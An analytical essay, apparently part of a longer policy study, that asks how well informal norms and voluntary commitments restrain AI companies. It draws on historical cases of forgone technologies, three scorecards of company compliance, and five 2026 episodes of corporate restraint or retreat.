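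Punishment is better evidence of a norm's strength when the punisher gives something up. Resigning in protest, which means losing a salary, is therefore stronger evidence than signing a petition. Sometimes people punish a violator because they already dislike the violator, much as Americans in Schwartz's experiment judged the same nuclear strike more harshly when Russia carried it out. If nobody punishes a breach, people may not care about the norm, or they may not know that anyone has broken it.

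### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

History offers a larger sample of restraint than the AI industry does. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has investigated three. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives rough estimates of what each act of restraint cost:

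| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after local opposition and accidents |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for Covid-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives | Ethics boards, which take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

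Most of these sums are losses to society, but C in the formula is the loss to whoever made the decision. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning their makers much more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the temptation in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so their temptation is probably greater.

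The cases are also weak evidence about informal norms because regulators enforced the norm in two of them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors, but it would also have broken the rules. The norm against geoengineering research comes closest to being purely informal, since researchers largely avoided the subject. In 2006 one prominent scientist broke that taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold. Evidently, many researchers were willing to work on it once someone respected had gone first.

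The sample's most serious flaw is that AI Impacts chose cases because restraint seemed to have occurred. Suppose that 100 technologies were tempting, that people resisted ten of them, and that there was a strong norm against nine of those ten. Norms would seem to work very well. But if there was also a strong norm against 60 of the 90 technologies that people went on to develop, people resisted only nine of the 69 technologies with such a norm, or 13%. That is still higher than the rate for technologies without one, which is one in 31, or 3%, but nobody could calculate either rate from the ten successes alone. The sample may also understate how well norms work, since technologies that nobody built leave few records.

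A partial remedy is to study failures alongside successes. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg does this for attempts to ban technologies. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. An international ban on lasers designed to blind people and the near-universal rejection of human cloning have both held since the 1990s. Sandberg thinks the second held because very few people wanted to clone humans, which means C in the formula was close to zero. He concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Training the largest AI models meets only the first of these conditions, and copying a model whose weights are public meets none. Most of Sandberg's examples are laws or treaties, though, and an informal norm would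 probably do worse.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have also graded AI companies directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was complying. Their results measure something different from the scores for written policies and the Future of Life Institute's grades:

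| Scoring | What it measures | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 16 companies | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83.3% | Mean of about 53% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 12 companies | Strength of written safety policies | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, 9 companies | Experts' grades for safety practice | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D− | Mistral, F |

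The details of the White House scores are more informative than the totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good marketing. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many did not make either. Neither result is much evidence of how strong the commitments are, because keeping them took little effort or brought other benefits.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is expensive and wins few customers, so compliance would be stronger evidence of a norm. Companies averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These low scores do not prove neglect, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret and some signatories build few models of their own.

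The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the second group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing did not cause much of the difference.

Vague promises are hard to score because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that copied the best feature of every competitor's policy would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the vagueness.

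The Future of Life Institute's index, which covers conduct more broadly, had seven outside experts grade the companies in June 2026. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode. But some of the companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors, so they still thought they owed an explanation. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey. It would be a worse sign for the norm if a company stopped explaining itself, but one unanswered survey is weak evidence that xAI has done so.

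The index's experts relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies reported. The institute also added measures of military work and safety incidents this time, so a lower grade does not always mean a company's conduct got worse.

### Five episodes of 2026

The same questions apply to the main episodes of restraint and retreat in 2026:

| Episode | Cost borne | Other motives | Competing duty | Reaction to any breach |
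|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | None; it avoided the cost of a possible pause | Keeping up with rivals | Doing safety research on the best models | Anthropic explained the change; critics objected, but investors still bought shares |
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use (from February) | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other sales | Fear that unreliable models would cause a disaster | National defence | Rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms; their employees protested |
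| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April to June) | Nine weeks of public sales | Publicity and a high price for selected customers | Equipping defenders | No clear breach |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks of training, and a longer delay to its largest run | Fear of liability; possibly an excuse for weak results | None that anyone pressed strongly | Google and Meta did not visibly follow, and suffered no known penalty |
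| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks on one training run | The share sale, its image and a lead over China | Staying ahead of authoritarian states | Google and Meta again did not visibly follow |

Anthropic's military limits are the best evidence here of restraint that cost money. Its executives later estimated losses in the billions, but those losses are evidence of restraint only to the extent that the executives foresaw them. Even the $200 million is small for a company of Anthropic's size, and a fatal error by an unreliable weapon might have cost it more. The limits were also narrow. The Future of Life Institute recounts that interviewers pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the model, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because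 a human had made the final decision.

The dispute also provides little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep the limits if they conflicted with a duty it accepted. The company supported most military work and never agreed that defending the country required these two uses, so it may have considered D small. OpenAI and xAI evidently valued working with the Pentagon more than keeping Anthropic's version of the limits.

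With Mythos Preview, the publicity and the high price may have offset the whole cost, so the formula gives no reliable lower bound for N. The episode is better evidence about the competing duty. Anthropic accepted that defenders needed the model and met that duty by making an exception for them, so it never had to choose between the duty and the norm.

OpenAI had no strong competing duty when it paused in August, so we can't infer from the pause how it would behave if officials insisted that the country needed the model at once. The pause does suggest that a threshold written in advance can slow a developer down for a while. Google and Meta carried on, but this is weak evidence that they breached the norm, because nobody outside the companies knows whether their models had reached a similar level of danger.

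If Lifland is right that Anthropic's training delay sets it back by only a few days, the benefit to the company's image could easily have outweighed the lost time. Amodei plainly accepts a duty to keep ahead of authoritarian states, but so short a delay barely conflicts with that duty.

The abandoned promise is the only one of the five cases in which Anthropic gave way, so it should put an upper limit on what the promise was worth to the company. That limit is very high, because if Anthropic had paused alone, it might have lost its place among the leading developers, and with it most of a valuation in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company could value its promise at many billions and still refuse to give up that much. Anthropic's explanation is more informative than the amount at stake. The company disputed whether a developer should have to pause alone but did not deny that the danger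 was real, which by Zimmermann and colleagues' test is the less damaging kind of challenge. But it wrote the exception into its standing policy, and their finding is less reassuring when a dispute over how to apply a norm becomes permanent.
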